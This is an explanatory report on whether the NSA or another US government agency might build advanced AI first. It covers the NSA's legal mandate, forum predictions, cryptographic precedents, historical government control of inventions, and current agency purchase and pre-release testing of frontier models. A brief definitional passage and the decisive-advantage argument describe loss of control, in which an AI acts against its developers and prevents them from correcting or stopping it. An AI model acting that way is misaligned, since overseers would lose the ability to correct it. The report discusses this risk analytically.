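# Should a government agency try to build advanced AI first? The national security case for and against a state race

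## What would it mean for a government agency to get advanced AI first?

Private companies build the most capable publicly known artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A state could still get ahead of them by building a better system itself, perhaps in secret, or by taking charge of a company that was about to build one. In the United States, people who discuss this possibility have often thought of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The national security debate over whether a state should try this covers questions ranging from how fast AI will improve to whether nuclear deterrence would survive if the state succeeded.

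### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers make these models by running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips. The computing power this takes, measured in operations or in chips, is called compute. Compute matters here because it requires physical chips, which are made in factories and housed in data centres. For this reason, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that only rich states that control laboratories, data centres and chip plants could build the most advanced systems.

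Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might surpass people as much as people surpass frogs or fieldmice. Nobody knows when either will arrive. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have quickly moved earlier since then, and a few researchers think AGI is already here.

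Official American usage has made the word "superintelligence" ambiguous. In October 2026 President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" as a name for the whole technology, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), so the name does not mean that the force will build superintelligence. It is a task force with 120 days to write a report, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that it will not work as a research laboratory.

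Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it, either because their fixes fail or because the system is capable enough to prevent them. The term does not include a faulty program that engineers soon patch.

### The NSA and its legal position

President Truman ordered the NSA's creation in a secret memorandum in 1952. One of the agency's two missions is signals intelligence, which means collecting information from the electronic signals of foreign targets. The NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* includes signals from communications, radars and weapons systems. The targets must be foreign powers, organisations or persons, or international terrorists. The White House's *Executive Order 12333* (1981), which President Bush last amended in 2008, governs this work. It gives the agency a near-monopoly, since no other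 department may do signals intelligence unless the Secretary of Defense delegates it.

The NSA's other mission is protective. Its director is also the national manager for "national security systems". This legal category covers federal information systems used for intelligence, for codes and ciphers, for commanding military forces, or inside weapons, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). *The NSA and Accountability in an Era of Big Data* (2014) lists the protective tasks as setting standards, monitoring the security of communications and testing systems for weak points.

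Both missions give the agency a reason to care about AI, largely because of the same capability. The House committee's summary describes frontier models that can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them with little human help. The agency could use such a model both to break into foreign systems and to find the holes in American systems before somebody else does.

The NSA answers to two officials, the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence. According to its *Mission & Combat Support* page, it is a combat support agency within the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name for itself, and the Secretary acts as the government's executive agent for signals intelligence. The NSA also belongs to the intelligence community, the group of American spy agencies under the Director, who sets intelligence priorities and directs how the agencies carry out the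 national intelligence budget. Under the 1981 order, the Secretary needs the Director's agreement to fill the post of NSA director. A large AI project at the NSA would therefore probably need the support of both officials or an instruction from the president.

The order does not clearly authorize such a project. It lists eight duties for the NSA's director, and building general-purpose AI is not among them. It does let the Secretary of Defense carry out or pay for research on technical systems "relating to authorized intelligence functions". That phrase easily covers a model for translation or codebreaking, but lawyers would have to read it generously, or ask for new authority, to cover a system meant to do most of what humans can do. This is an inference from the public text, and classified directives may add to it.

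The NSA keeps this work secret because, it says, its sources are fragile and revealing "any significant detail" outside classified channels damages national security. A target who learns that someone is listening can change phones, for example. A 1959 provision, now in the U.S. Code, lets the agency decline to disclose its organisation, functions, activities, and even the number and salaries of its staff.

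Spending is nearly as hard to see. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives a total of $81.9 billion, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives a total of $50.0 billion. Neither office breaks its total down. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 put the NSA's budget at about $10.8 billion at the time.

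An NSA project to build AGI could be secret from the public but known to the agency's overseers, which include the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress, a special court, the Justice Department and an inspector general. For outsiders, the lack of public information about such a project is weak evidence that none exists. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that any state could hide a project as large as superintelligence would need. Outsiders have three kinds of evidence, which deserve different amounts of trust: official documents, press reports from unnamed sources, and inferences from things like budgets, hiring and construction.

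### Four degrees of state involvement

"The government gets AI first" can describe quite different arrangements.

In the loosest sense, an agency could get advanced AI first by buying it. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four American developers of frontier models. The company that builds a model has it before any customer does, so the agency can at best be first among governments to use it well. That may matter more than it seems. Katzke and Futerman point out that with AGI, as opposed to superintelligence, the advantage might go to the state that spreads it through its economy rather than the one that leads in developing it.

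A government can also test models before release, and restrict them. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the executive order Trump signed on June 2, 2026 provides for classified benchmarks run by the NSA and a review window before release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that agencies had until August 1 to set up the benchmarking and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order provides for testing but not restriction. It encourages developers to grant early access but does not require it, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) note that it disclaims any intention to create a licensing regime. Under this order, being first means learning what a model can do before it is released. If a later law made the review binding, and the government could keep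 a model off the market while using it itself, being first would mean having exclusive possession of a model the government did not build.

Directing a company's project goes further. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make firms accept government orders and put them ahead of other work. In March 2020 Trump invoked it to have General Motors make ventilators. The government decided what to make and how urgently, and the company's engineers did the work. An equivalent order to an AI developer, or a contract with enough conditions, could determine what a model is for, when it is deployed and who can use it. The state would then be the first to control the system, but the knowledge of how to build another would stay with the company's employees, who can resign.

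At the far end of state involvement, the government builds and owns the system. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, the US Army's programme to make the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman judged at the end of that year that the idea had not yet much affected American policy. Under state ownership, getting advanced AI "first" literally means that the state holds the model, the chips and the know-how, and the rest of the world may not find out for some time.

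These arrangements overlap. Even the Manhattan Project relied heavily on private contractors. A workable definition of a state project is a project in which a government makes at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying AGI or superintelligence. Ownership clearly qualifies, while buying and testing do not. Direction qualifies if the government makes enough of those decisions, which outsiders may find hard to judge if they cannot read the contract.

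### Why anyone thinks the order of arrival matters

"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a remark that Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* repeats. For most technologies this would be an odd thing to worry about. A country that gets a new jet engine a year late has a worse air force for a year. The case for treating AI differently depends on a chain of assumptions:

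1. AI systems become able to do much of the research that improves AI.
2. This makes progress much faster, and not just somewhat faster.
3. Rivals cannot close the gap by theft or imitation, and do not wreck the project before it finishes.
4. The leading state can turn better AI into military power quickly.
5. That power is enough to defeat other states' nuclear deterrents.
6. The leading state stays in control of what it has built.

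If all six hold, a modest research lead might become a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to overpower all others, including nuclear powers.

The first step has the most support. AI coding agents already do a good deal of AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues say this is arguably the start of a feedback loop in which each generation of systems helps produce the next. The loop could work through better software, better chips and more chip factories. Rendall and colleagues also cite sceptics, such as the philosopher David Thorstad, who dispute that it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

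An invented example illustrates the second and third assumptions. Suppose that country A is six months ahead of country B, and that research runs ten times faster once a country's AI reaches a certain level. (The tenfold figure is in line with a forecast of a century's technological progress in a decade, made by the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse and quoted by Rendall and colleagues.) A reaches the level in January. By July, when B reaches it, A's lead has grown from six months of ordinary research to five years. On the calendar, however, B is still only six months behind, and if both now move at the same tenfold speed, the gap stops growing. A therefore has a limited time to use its advantage, and the lead is decisive only if A can do something irreversible in that time. If the speed-up is gentler, A may never get that chance. Katzke and Futerman argue that gradual improvement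 would let other states keep rough parity through their own projects. Effective spying by B would also shorten the time A has.

The fourth and fifth assumptions concern the leader's ability to do something irreversible. Even brilliant designs have to go through procurement, manufacturing and training before they change a war. And a nuclear power deters attack by being able to strike back, so the leader would need to remove that ability. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create a missile defence that stops every missile. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if the other side had superintelligence. Nobody has evidence that would settle this, since these systems do not exist.

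The last assumption is easy to forget. If the leader loses control, whatever advantage the system confers does not belong to the leader.

An argument with this many steps is less likely to be right than it seems when each step is read separately. Someone who gives each of the six steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 26%. That is still a high probability for an outcome this large, and governments may act on much lower ones. Rendall and colleagues observe that the mere prospect of one state's dominance could set off an arms race, whether or not such dominance is really possible.

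### What people disagree about

Whether a state *will* be first is a predictive question. The answer depends on money, talent, compute and how readily governments take over private work, as well as on which of the four arrangements one has in mind.

Whether a state should try to get advanced AI first is a separate question. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects those who have superintelligence to dominate those who do not, a view that easily leads to wanting one's own side to get it. Katzke and Futerman accept his premise for the sake of argument but conclude that, because the technology would be so powerful, racing for it would endanger the state that races. Someone who rejects the chain above can think both positions are exaggerated and still want the NSA to buy good software.

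The remaining dispute is over secrecy. Secrecy might protect a project from theft and sabotage, but it would also hide the project from voters, outside scientists and any foreign government that might hold back if it could see what the other side was doing. Favouring a state project doesn't commit someone to favouring secrecy, and a person who expects a secret project may dread it.

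## Why was the NSA expected to get there first, and has that held up?

Between about 2011 and 2018, people on internet forums argued that the NSA was likely to build AGI first. They reasoned from the agency's size and from the history of cryptography, where spy agencies had known things for years that academics did not. None of them claimed to know of an AGI programme.

### The argument on the forums

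In June 2011 the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that wanted to design a safe superintelligence. They argued over whether the first group to set off an intelligence explosion would quickly control much of the world. Hanson thought it very unlikely that one team could find a design that would take it from nothing to world domination in weeks. The debate was discussed on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, under the heading *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*. One commenter objected that Hanson's reasoning did not cover nation-states, which start with a large share of the world's research resources and are better at keeping secrets. Another offered the NSA as proof that a secretive organisation can get ahead and stay ahead if it is big and rich enough. This commenter expected any superintelligence the agency built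 to stay secret and "probably remain chained up in their basement".

According to the commenters, Hanson argued separately that governments would be too stupid to notice what was coming. Someone replied that noticing was the job of the NSA and of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. On this view, the main doubt was whether the generals would take their own scientists seriously and head office would approve the work. Hanson also regarded the Manhattan Project as a wartime anomaly and pointed out that governments had never managed to contain encryption or supercomputers for long. The reply was that they might not need long, since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and four years would be ample for an AI that was improving itself.

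The claim that the NSA would get there first appears most plainly in *A singularity scenario* (Porter, 2012), a post of 17 March 2012 that discussed a *Wired* story about the huge data centre the agency was building at Bluffdale, Utah. Porter presented the post as an idea for a novel in which devout Mormon computer scientists inside the project try to shape the values of America's first superintelligence. After readers voted it down, he explained in a comment that he was more serious about the setting than the plot. He argued that the NSA had billions of dollars and thousands of mathematicians with doctorates, and that its mission required it to stay first in theoretical computer science. He thought that whether the agency or the Singularity Institute was likelier to create the first AGI "can hardly be in doubt". Google, IBM or the Russian security service might conceivably do it, but he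 put the NSA well ahead of them all. One reader agreed, and thought the agency's only weakness was that it might be too slow.

In a later version of the argument, from 2018, the author thought that an intelligence service could win a decisive advantage without superintelligence, by using narrow AI, meaning AI that is very good at one kind of task, such as breaking codes or finding patterns in intercepted data. The model was the Allied machine that broke the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. Besides gaining information, the Allies could tell that they were ahead, because the Germans would have changed to harder codes if they had been able to do the same. The author named the NSA and the Chinese government as the most likely places for a modern equivalent. A secret programme could draw on everything that academics published while publishing nothing itself, so it would always be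 a step ahead.

The same author warned that searching public sources for the most serious projects was useless because those projects would be secret. That makes the claim very hard to test, so the argument has to rely on precedent.

### What happened in cryptography

Agencies working in secret have been ahead of public researchers before. Two cases are documented well enough to show how far ahead the agencies were and what they did with their lead.

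Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and somebody had to deliver it. Public-key cryptography removes the need to deliver a secret key. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key private, and only that key can decrypt the message. In RSA, the best-known version, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers. A computer can multiply the primes almost instantly, but nobody has found a practical way for today's computers to recover them from the product.

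Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found RSA the following year. In December 1997 GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, announced that its own staff had made the same discoveries earlier. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), James Ellis first showed that such a scheme could exist, Clifford Cocks described what was essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found something very like the Diffie–Hellman method in 1974. The NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the 1973 system, but the internal report of November 1973 carries Cocks's name, so Schneier's version is probably right. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of this work,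 and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the British claim.

GCHQ's lead was short. Williamson was two years ahead of Diffie and Hellman, and Cocks was four years ahead of RSA. GCHQ kept the work secret for 24 years, but for most of that time cryptographers outside the agency already knew the methods.

GCHQ also did little with its discovery. Schneier thinks that its mathematicians "never understood its significance", and his explanation is plausible. Armies send keys down a chain of command, and soldiers do not need to exchange secrets with strangers, whereas businesses and private individuals often do. The problem that public-key cryptography solves was therefore hard to see from inside a military organisation, and the idea of a digital signature did not occur to GCHQ at all. The first military device to use the technique came in the 1980s,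 long after academics had explained it publicly. A secret AI laboratory could likewise have an idea first and fail to see its uses.

The other case gives a longer lead. IBM designed a cipher called the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds using small lookup tables called S-boxes. Outsiders suspected for years that the tables hid a deliberate weakness.

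Biham and Shamir (1990) then published a new kind of attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the encrypted results. Some differences between the results appear more often than they would by chance, and these reveal parts of the key. The method broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. It was still faster than trying all 2<sup>56</sup> possible keys against versions of up to fifteen rounds, though the real cipher has sixteen.

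This was deliberate. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* reports that IBM's design team knew of the attack in 1974. Don Coppersmith, a member of that team, revealed this shortly before the book went to the publisher, and the authors added a remark about it. His paper *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* later set out some of the safeguards the team had built in. Because of them, an attacker needs more than 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of chosen text, about a million gigabytes, to break the full cipher this way.

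So secret research was about sixteen years ahead of public research, but the people known to have held that lead worked for IBM, a private company that had reached the frontier of the NSA's own speciality. IBM found the attack and kept it secret, reportedly because the NSA asked it to. The agency evidently understood what IBM had found, but the public record does not settle whether it already knew.

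### Was the lead ever 20 or 30 years?

A commenter on the 2018 argument who had worked in cryptography wrote that the NSA was 20 to 30 years ahead of public research. The commenter said that people in the field generally believed this, and that the agency's mathematicians mostly ignored academia because it was behind.

The documented leads are two, four and sixteen years. A longer lead might still be classified, so the higher figure could be right in some cases, but as a general estimate it rests on one person's account of what colleagues believed. The GCHQ case is also an example of how easy it is to mistake the age of a secret for the length of a lead.

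The NSA once had cryptography almost to itself, but its lead seems to have narrowed in the 1990s. Schneier's *Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis* describes two powerful new attacks on DES. The cipher's designers had prepared for the differential attack but apparently not for the linear one, since the S-boxes give no special protection against it. This suggests that academics had found something the designers had missed. The history of the Secure Hash Algorithm, an NSA design for producing short fingerprints of files, also suggests that the gap had narrowed. The agency corrected an unexplained flaw in it in the mid-1990s, and French researchers published an attack on the original version in 1998, which puts the NSA's lead at about three years.

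If the commenter's figure of 20 to 30 years also applied to AI, the NSA should have been close to AGI by 2018. If it didn't, why had the agency missed the chance? The commenter saw no reason to think the NSA was ahead in AI, because it cared mainly about signals intelligence, where the key insights came from number theory and similar fields. It therefore recruited talented pure mathematicians, whereas building AI takes people who can engineer and program.

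### Why AI is a harder field to lead in secret

A new attack on a cipher is mathematics that a few clever people can find, check on paper and keep secret. But in modern AI, researchers mostly learn whether an idea is any good by training models with it. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so someone has to fund large experiments too.

Building advanced AI costs far more than an intelligence agency spends on research. By one estimate, the hardware used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $780 million, with a plausible range from $390 million to $1.6 billion. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* mentions that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had announced $2 billion for AI over five years. That is $400 million a year for a whole national research programme, or about half the estimated cost of GPT-4's hardware.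 Aschenbrenner forecasts a single cluster of chips costing around $100 billion. That would be about nine times the NSA's leaked 2013 budget, and more than the National Intelligence Program request for 2027.

The US government could raise that much if it wanted to. The Manhattan Project took about 0.3% of US output from 1943 to 1945, and the same share of three years' output today would exceed $200 billion. But the NSA couldn't take that much from its existing budget. Officials would have to ask Congress for the money or hide the spending on a scale with no recent parallel.

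*Utah Data Center* describes the site that caught Porter's imagination as more than five times the size of the US Capitol and meant for capturing, storing and analysing intercepted communications. Press reports at the time put its planned electricity demand at about 65 megawatts. The largest AI data centres of 2026, which companies run, need more than ten times as much. They also need different hardware, because storing intercepted messages takes a lot of disk space, while a frontier model needs enormous numbers of specialised chips that every AI company wants and very few suppliers provide.

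Staff may be the hardest thing for a government to get, because the people who know how to train frontier models work for companies that pay far more than the federal government can. The government could still recruit them by appealing to patriotism, as it did with physicists in the 1940s, but their colleagues would probably notice their absence. In a 2024 forum exchange, one commenter was almost certain that a secret Manhattan Project for AI already existed. Another replied that the top researchers had not visibly left public life. The first pointed out that Truman had not heard of the atomic project until he became president. But secrets are easier to keep from politicians than from people in the same field. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American nuclear scientists had stopped publishing, and he wrote to Stalin about it.

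The exchange left open the possibility that the secret programme consists of the companies themselves, with their researchers already working towards a government's ends. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence for this. It would also differ from what Porter had imagined, since the companies would still have the talent and the chips.

The idea that a secret programme can read everyone else's research has also held up poorly, because it assumed that the best work would be published. The leading companies have since stopped publishing most details of how they train their frontier models, so a government laboratory that relied on journals would fall behind them. The NSA is also not allowed to simply eavesdrop on these companies, because they are American.

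Schneier's *NSA on the Future of National Cybersecurity* quotes an article by Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's general counsel, who warned that technology would change too fast for the government to adapt and that the flood of data would put extraordinary economic and political power in private hands. He was writing about cybersecurity in general, and an official who wants policymakers to act has reason to sound worried. Still, his warning is hard to reconcile with an agency that believed itself decades ahead in AI.

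### How often has the US government controlled a major invention?

To estimate the chance that the US government as a whole, not just the NSA, would control the first AGI, a research fellow in AI governance counted how often the government had controlled important technologies in the past. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways had collected the cases, which run from 1886 to 2023 and include the computer and the first synthetic virus. Each technology resembles AGI in some respect, such as having spread through the whole economy or having both civilian and military uses.

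Control means roughly the same thing as it does in a state project, which is making at least half of the important decisions. It is judged just before the technology first succeeds. Fractions in the table represent shared control.

| Technologies | Cases | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| Developed in war or cold war | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| Developed in peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
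| High cost | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Low to medium cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

War here means the two world wars and the Cold War. A technology is high-cost if its cost, as a share of the economy at the time, would be equivalent to more than a billion dollars today. AGI looks likely to be expensive, so the author gave high-cost technologies three times the weight of the others, which raised the overall figure from 28% to 31%. A scenario with ten years of cold war between the United States and China gave 30%, and one with ten years of peace gave 20%.

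The author calls these exploratory guesses, and a small change in the data could alter them. If the government had controlled two of the eight costly technologies instead of three, the rate would be 25%, almost the same as for cheaper ones. Comparing war with peace is nearly the same as comparing the years from 1914 to 1991 with all other years, so anything else unusual about that period could explain the gap. The two effects also overlap, because governments spend most heavily on technology when they are at war or expect to be, so it would be a mistake to add the two adjustments together.

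In the study, the government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 technologies. Its own employees completed 6.04 of them, or 22% of all the cases, and contractors completed 1.67, or 22% of the government-controlled cases. So when the government was in charge, its own people usually finished the job, but to do the same in AI it would first have to hire the people.

The sharpest criticism was that the study coded the aeroplane and the decoding of the human genome as cases with no government control. A reader pointed out that Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during the Second World War, and that Washington had started, largely funded and directed the genome project. The author replied that nearly all the labels came from Anderson-Samways, who took the Wright brothers as the aeroplane's inventors, and that the labels were a reasonable approximation on average. This partly answers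 the objection about the aeroplane, but not the one about the genome. If each counts as one full case, recoding the genome alone raises the overall rate to about 32%, and recoding both raises it to about 35%.

The reader also objected to the Wright brothers example. If the original invention counts as the crucial step, then the crucial step in AI was the invention of neural networks decades ago, and the question of who controls AGI would already have an answer. The author conceded that nobody knows whether the decisive step will be a scientific breakthrough, a huge increase in scale or a new combination of existing methods. One could instead measure government control at each stage of a technology and weight the stages, but the author had not had time to do this.

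A more basic objection than the two doubtful labels is that the study counts only who controls a project when it succeeds. The state played no part in inventing the aeroplane but dominated aviation once it mattered in war. If AI follows that course, with companies building the first AGI and the government taking charge later, the study would count it as a case without government control. But it would count a government as in control if it took over a company's project shortly before success, even if it had contributed nothing before then. For the whole government, 28% is a reasonable starting point. The estimate should be much lower for an NSA project that builds AGI itself, because the chips and the people are largely at companies.

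### Customer or owner?

Aschenbrenner thinks the state will step in. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that around 2026 or 2027 the US government would begin to ask whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He expected the core research team to move to a secure location by 2028. No such move was publicly known by October 2026, but his deadline had not yet passed.

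Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) answered him a month later in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*. He accepts that investment will grow enormously, that this will be enough for AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but he denies that nationalisation follows. Electricity was also powerful, spread quickly and became essential to every tank and missile, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for it. Steel and explosives have similar histories. Armies depend on all three, and governments buy them, often without being the largest customer.

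Tabarrok's explanation is that a state can protect a weapon without controlling everything that goes into it. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but nobody can build one from those alone, so the government leaves the early stages of production open and keeps the last few secret. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the state oversees an unusually large part of the supply chain. The main question for Tabarrok is therefore whether AGI will be more like a bomb, which is a weapon as soon as it exists, or more like electricity, which has to be combined with other things first. He expects it to be more like electricity. The models of 2024 needed a lot of extra software, called scaffolding, to do useful work. In a test of real software engineering, GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems, while a product that added scaffolding to a model solved between 14% and 23%. An army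 could buy the model and keep its own scaffolding and data secret.

That evidence is weaker now, because companies sell coding agents that include both the model and the scaffolding, which leaves much less work for the customer. The argument about secret data has held up better, since no company can train its model on the NSA's intercepts without the agency's help.

One commenter also objected that the internet is a poor example of private invention, because the Pentagon paid for its predecessor. Another thought the comparison with electricity missed the hard part. Scaffolding is cheap, and a few engineers can build it in months. The main obstacle is the chips and the giant cluster, as enriching uranium is for a bomb, and a state that wants to deny AGI to a rival will want to control them. A thief who steals the finished model gets the benefit without paying for the hardware, so the government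 also has a reason to guard the company that built it. This seems the best reply to Tabarrok, because it gives the state a motive to get involved that it never had with steel, although guarding a company falls far short of owning it.

Timing could work against the state. One commenter suggested that governments might take notice only once an AI that can do research exists. By then the methods and chips may have spread so widely that shutting down the first developer would give governments a year at most. The state would do better if AI could do many ordinary jobs long before it could improve itself. The economic shock would warn governments, and they would have time to take control of most of the world's compute. Coding agents have made a long gap between the two look less likely than it did in 2024.

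Others thought that governments could get control whenever they chose, without a laboratory or a new law. Officials could offer a company help with network security in exchange for "a seat at the table" in its decisions, or threaten it with consequences if it ignored their advice. The NSA is well placed to make such an offer, since protecting systems is half of its mission and it already tests company models under the order of June 2026. If it gained control of AGI this way, it would not have needed any of the advantages that once led forum users to expect it to win.

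## What are US intelligence agencies doing with frontier AI now?

By December 2026, public evidence showed American intelligence agencies buying frontier models and preparing to test them before release. According to press reports, the government was also asking companies to pause some research and was holding back unreleased models. No public source showed an agency training its own frontier model.

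### Buying from the companies

In 2024 the Biden administration grew worried that Chinese spies and soldiers might adopt AI faster than American ones. It ordered the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to experiment more aggressively with the newest models and to work more closely with the companies that made them. Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* reports that, as a result, every American intelligence agency was using models from Anthropic and its competitors by July 2025.

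AI companies do much of the work of adapting their models for agencies. Anthropic's ordinary Claude model might refuse to handle a document with classified markings, so the company made Claude Gov, which accepts them and is better at the languages and dialects that agencies need. Companies usually make such versions by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new data, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model from scratch. An agency that runs a specially tuned model on its own secure servers is therefore still a customer of the company that built it.

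Agencies do build some software themselves. In 2025 many wanted to write their own "wrappers", software that sits around a company's chatbot, and this often left them far behind the latest public models. They were also building "agentic" models, which break a task into steps and carry it out. These were probably agents that run on company models, but the report's wording could also mean that agencies were building the models themselves. An insider called the NSA a pocket of excellence because it had worked for decades on older kinds of AI, such as voice recognition.

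The best-known case of 2026 involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a general release. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* relays a report, from two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had been trying since February to block Anthropic as a supplier and had argued in court that the company's tools threatened national security. They had fallen out because the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all legal purposes" and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

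If the report is right, the NSA wanted Mythos enough to use it while its parent department was in a dispute with the supplier. That would be odd if the NSA had an equally good model of its own, although it might still want to study a competitor's. The dispute also shows the limits of being a customer, because a supplier can refuse to sell for certain uses. British intelligence reportedly had access to Mythos too, through Britain's AI Security Institute.

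General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that, according to three people who spoke to Politico, he announced a joint task force in an internal email. It is meant to work out how models from companies such as OpenAI and Google can run safely on the most highly classified networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise. Anthropic estimates that tools like Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months. This may explain the hurry, since an agency that takes two years to approve a model for secret networks would lose most of the benefit of early access.

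Less dramatic uses probably account for more of the agency's work. In September 2026 the NSA's cybersecurity chief said AI would let analysts do work that now takes days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

There has also been unconfirmed talk of a $9 billion request for AI chips, more than eleven times the estimated cost of the hardware that trained GPT-4. Even if the figure is accurate, the request would not show that an agency planned to train a model, because running one for tens of thousands of analysts also takes many chips. An agency that keeps its data off the public internet has to put those chips in its own secure buildings or a contractor's.

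### Testing before release

The executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA its role in testing. According to ExecutiveGov, a developer may give federal officials a qualifying model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The evaluations are meant to determine when a model's hacking skill warrants closer government scrutiny. In August the White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter. The NSA can download those models only when everyone else can, and nobody can recall them after release.

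The NSA wants more access than the order guarantees. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said publicly in late August that the agency was talking to developers about getting "access to all the models". He did not name the companies or confirm that any had let the NSA use an unreleased model, so how far the agency had got by then is unknown. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency's role in the programme as key.

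The NSA's "access" could mean using a model on the company's own servers, where the company could cut the agency off, or running it in an environment that the government controls. If it held a copy there, the agency could keep using the model after a dispute with the company, and might be able to fine-tune it without telling anyone. It would still need the company or its staff to build the next model.

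A separate national security directive from the same month told defence and intelligence agencies to form closer partnerships with industry, get the most capable models to their staff quickly, and avoid relying too much on any one supplier. The directive treats the agencies as large customers of AI companies. The instruction about suppliers may reflect the quarrel with Anthropic, which had shown that depending on one company can be inconvenient.

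Intelligence and civilian agencies share the work of testing AI. In October 2026 the NSA issued advice on AI-related incidents with a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that sets technical standards. In its announcement the NSA calls its own unit the Super Intelligence Security Center, which appears to be the AI Security Center renamed to match the government's new vocabulary.

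The cost of this work is unclear. The *Washington Sun*, citing unnamed sources, has reported that the government is spending billions on testing. The intelligence budget is large enough that such a sum could go unnoticed, but the figure remains tentative until an official or a second outlet supports it.

### The encryption episode

An argument over encryption became public in the first week of December 2026, giving the clearest view of how the NSA deals with the companies.

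Much of the internet relies on RSA and similar encryption methods. A large quantum computer, which computes with the states of quantum particles, could break some of them. NIST has therefore published "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics, and governments have been telling people to switch to them. A Trump order of June 2026 gave American agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. The plan rested on the assumption that the danger would come from quantum computers, which are still confined to research laboratories.

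On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three offices judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate warning that day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat".

ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* took this as the NSA contradicting a statement it had just signed. Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam offered a better explanation, which is that the two texts address different questions. Nobody can break well-implemented encryption today, but spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have the means, so a secret that has to last until 2045 is already at some risk. An agency that guards military secrets has to worry about this much more than an online shop does.

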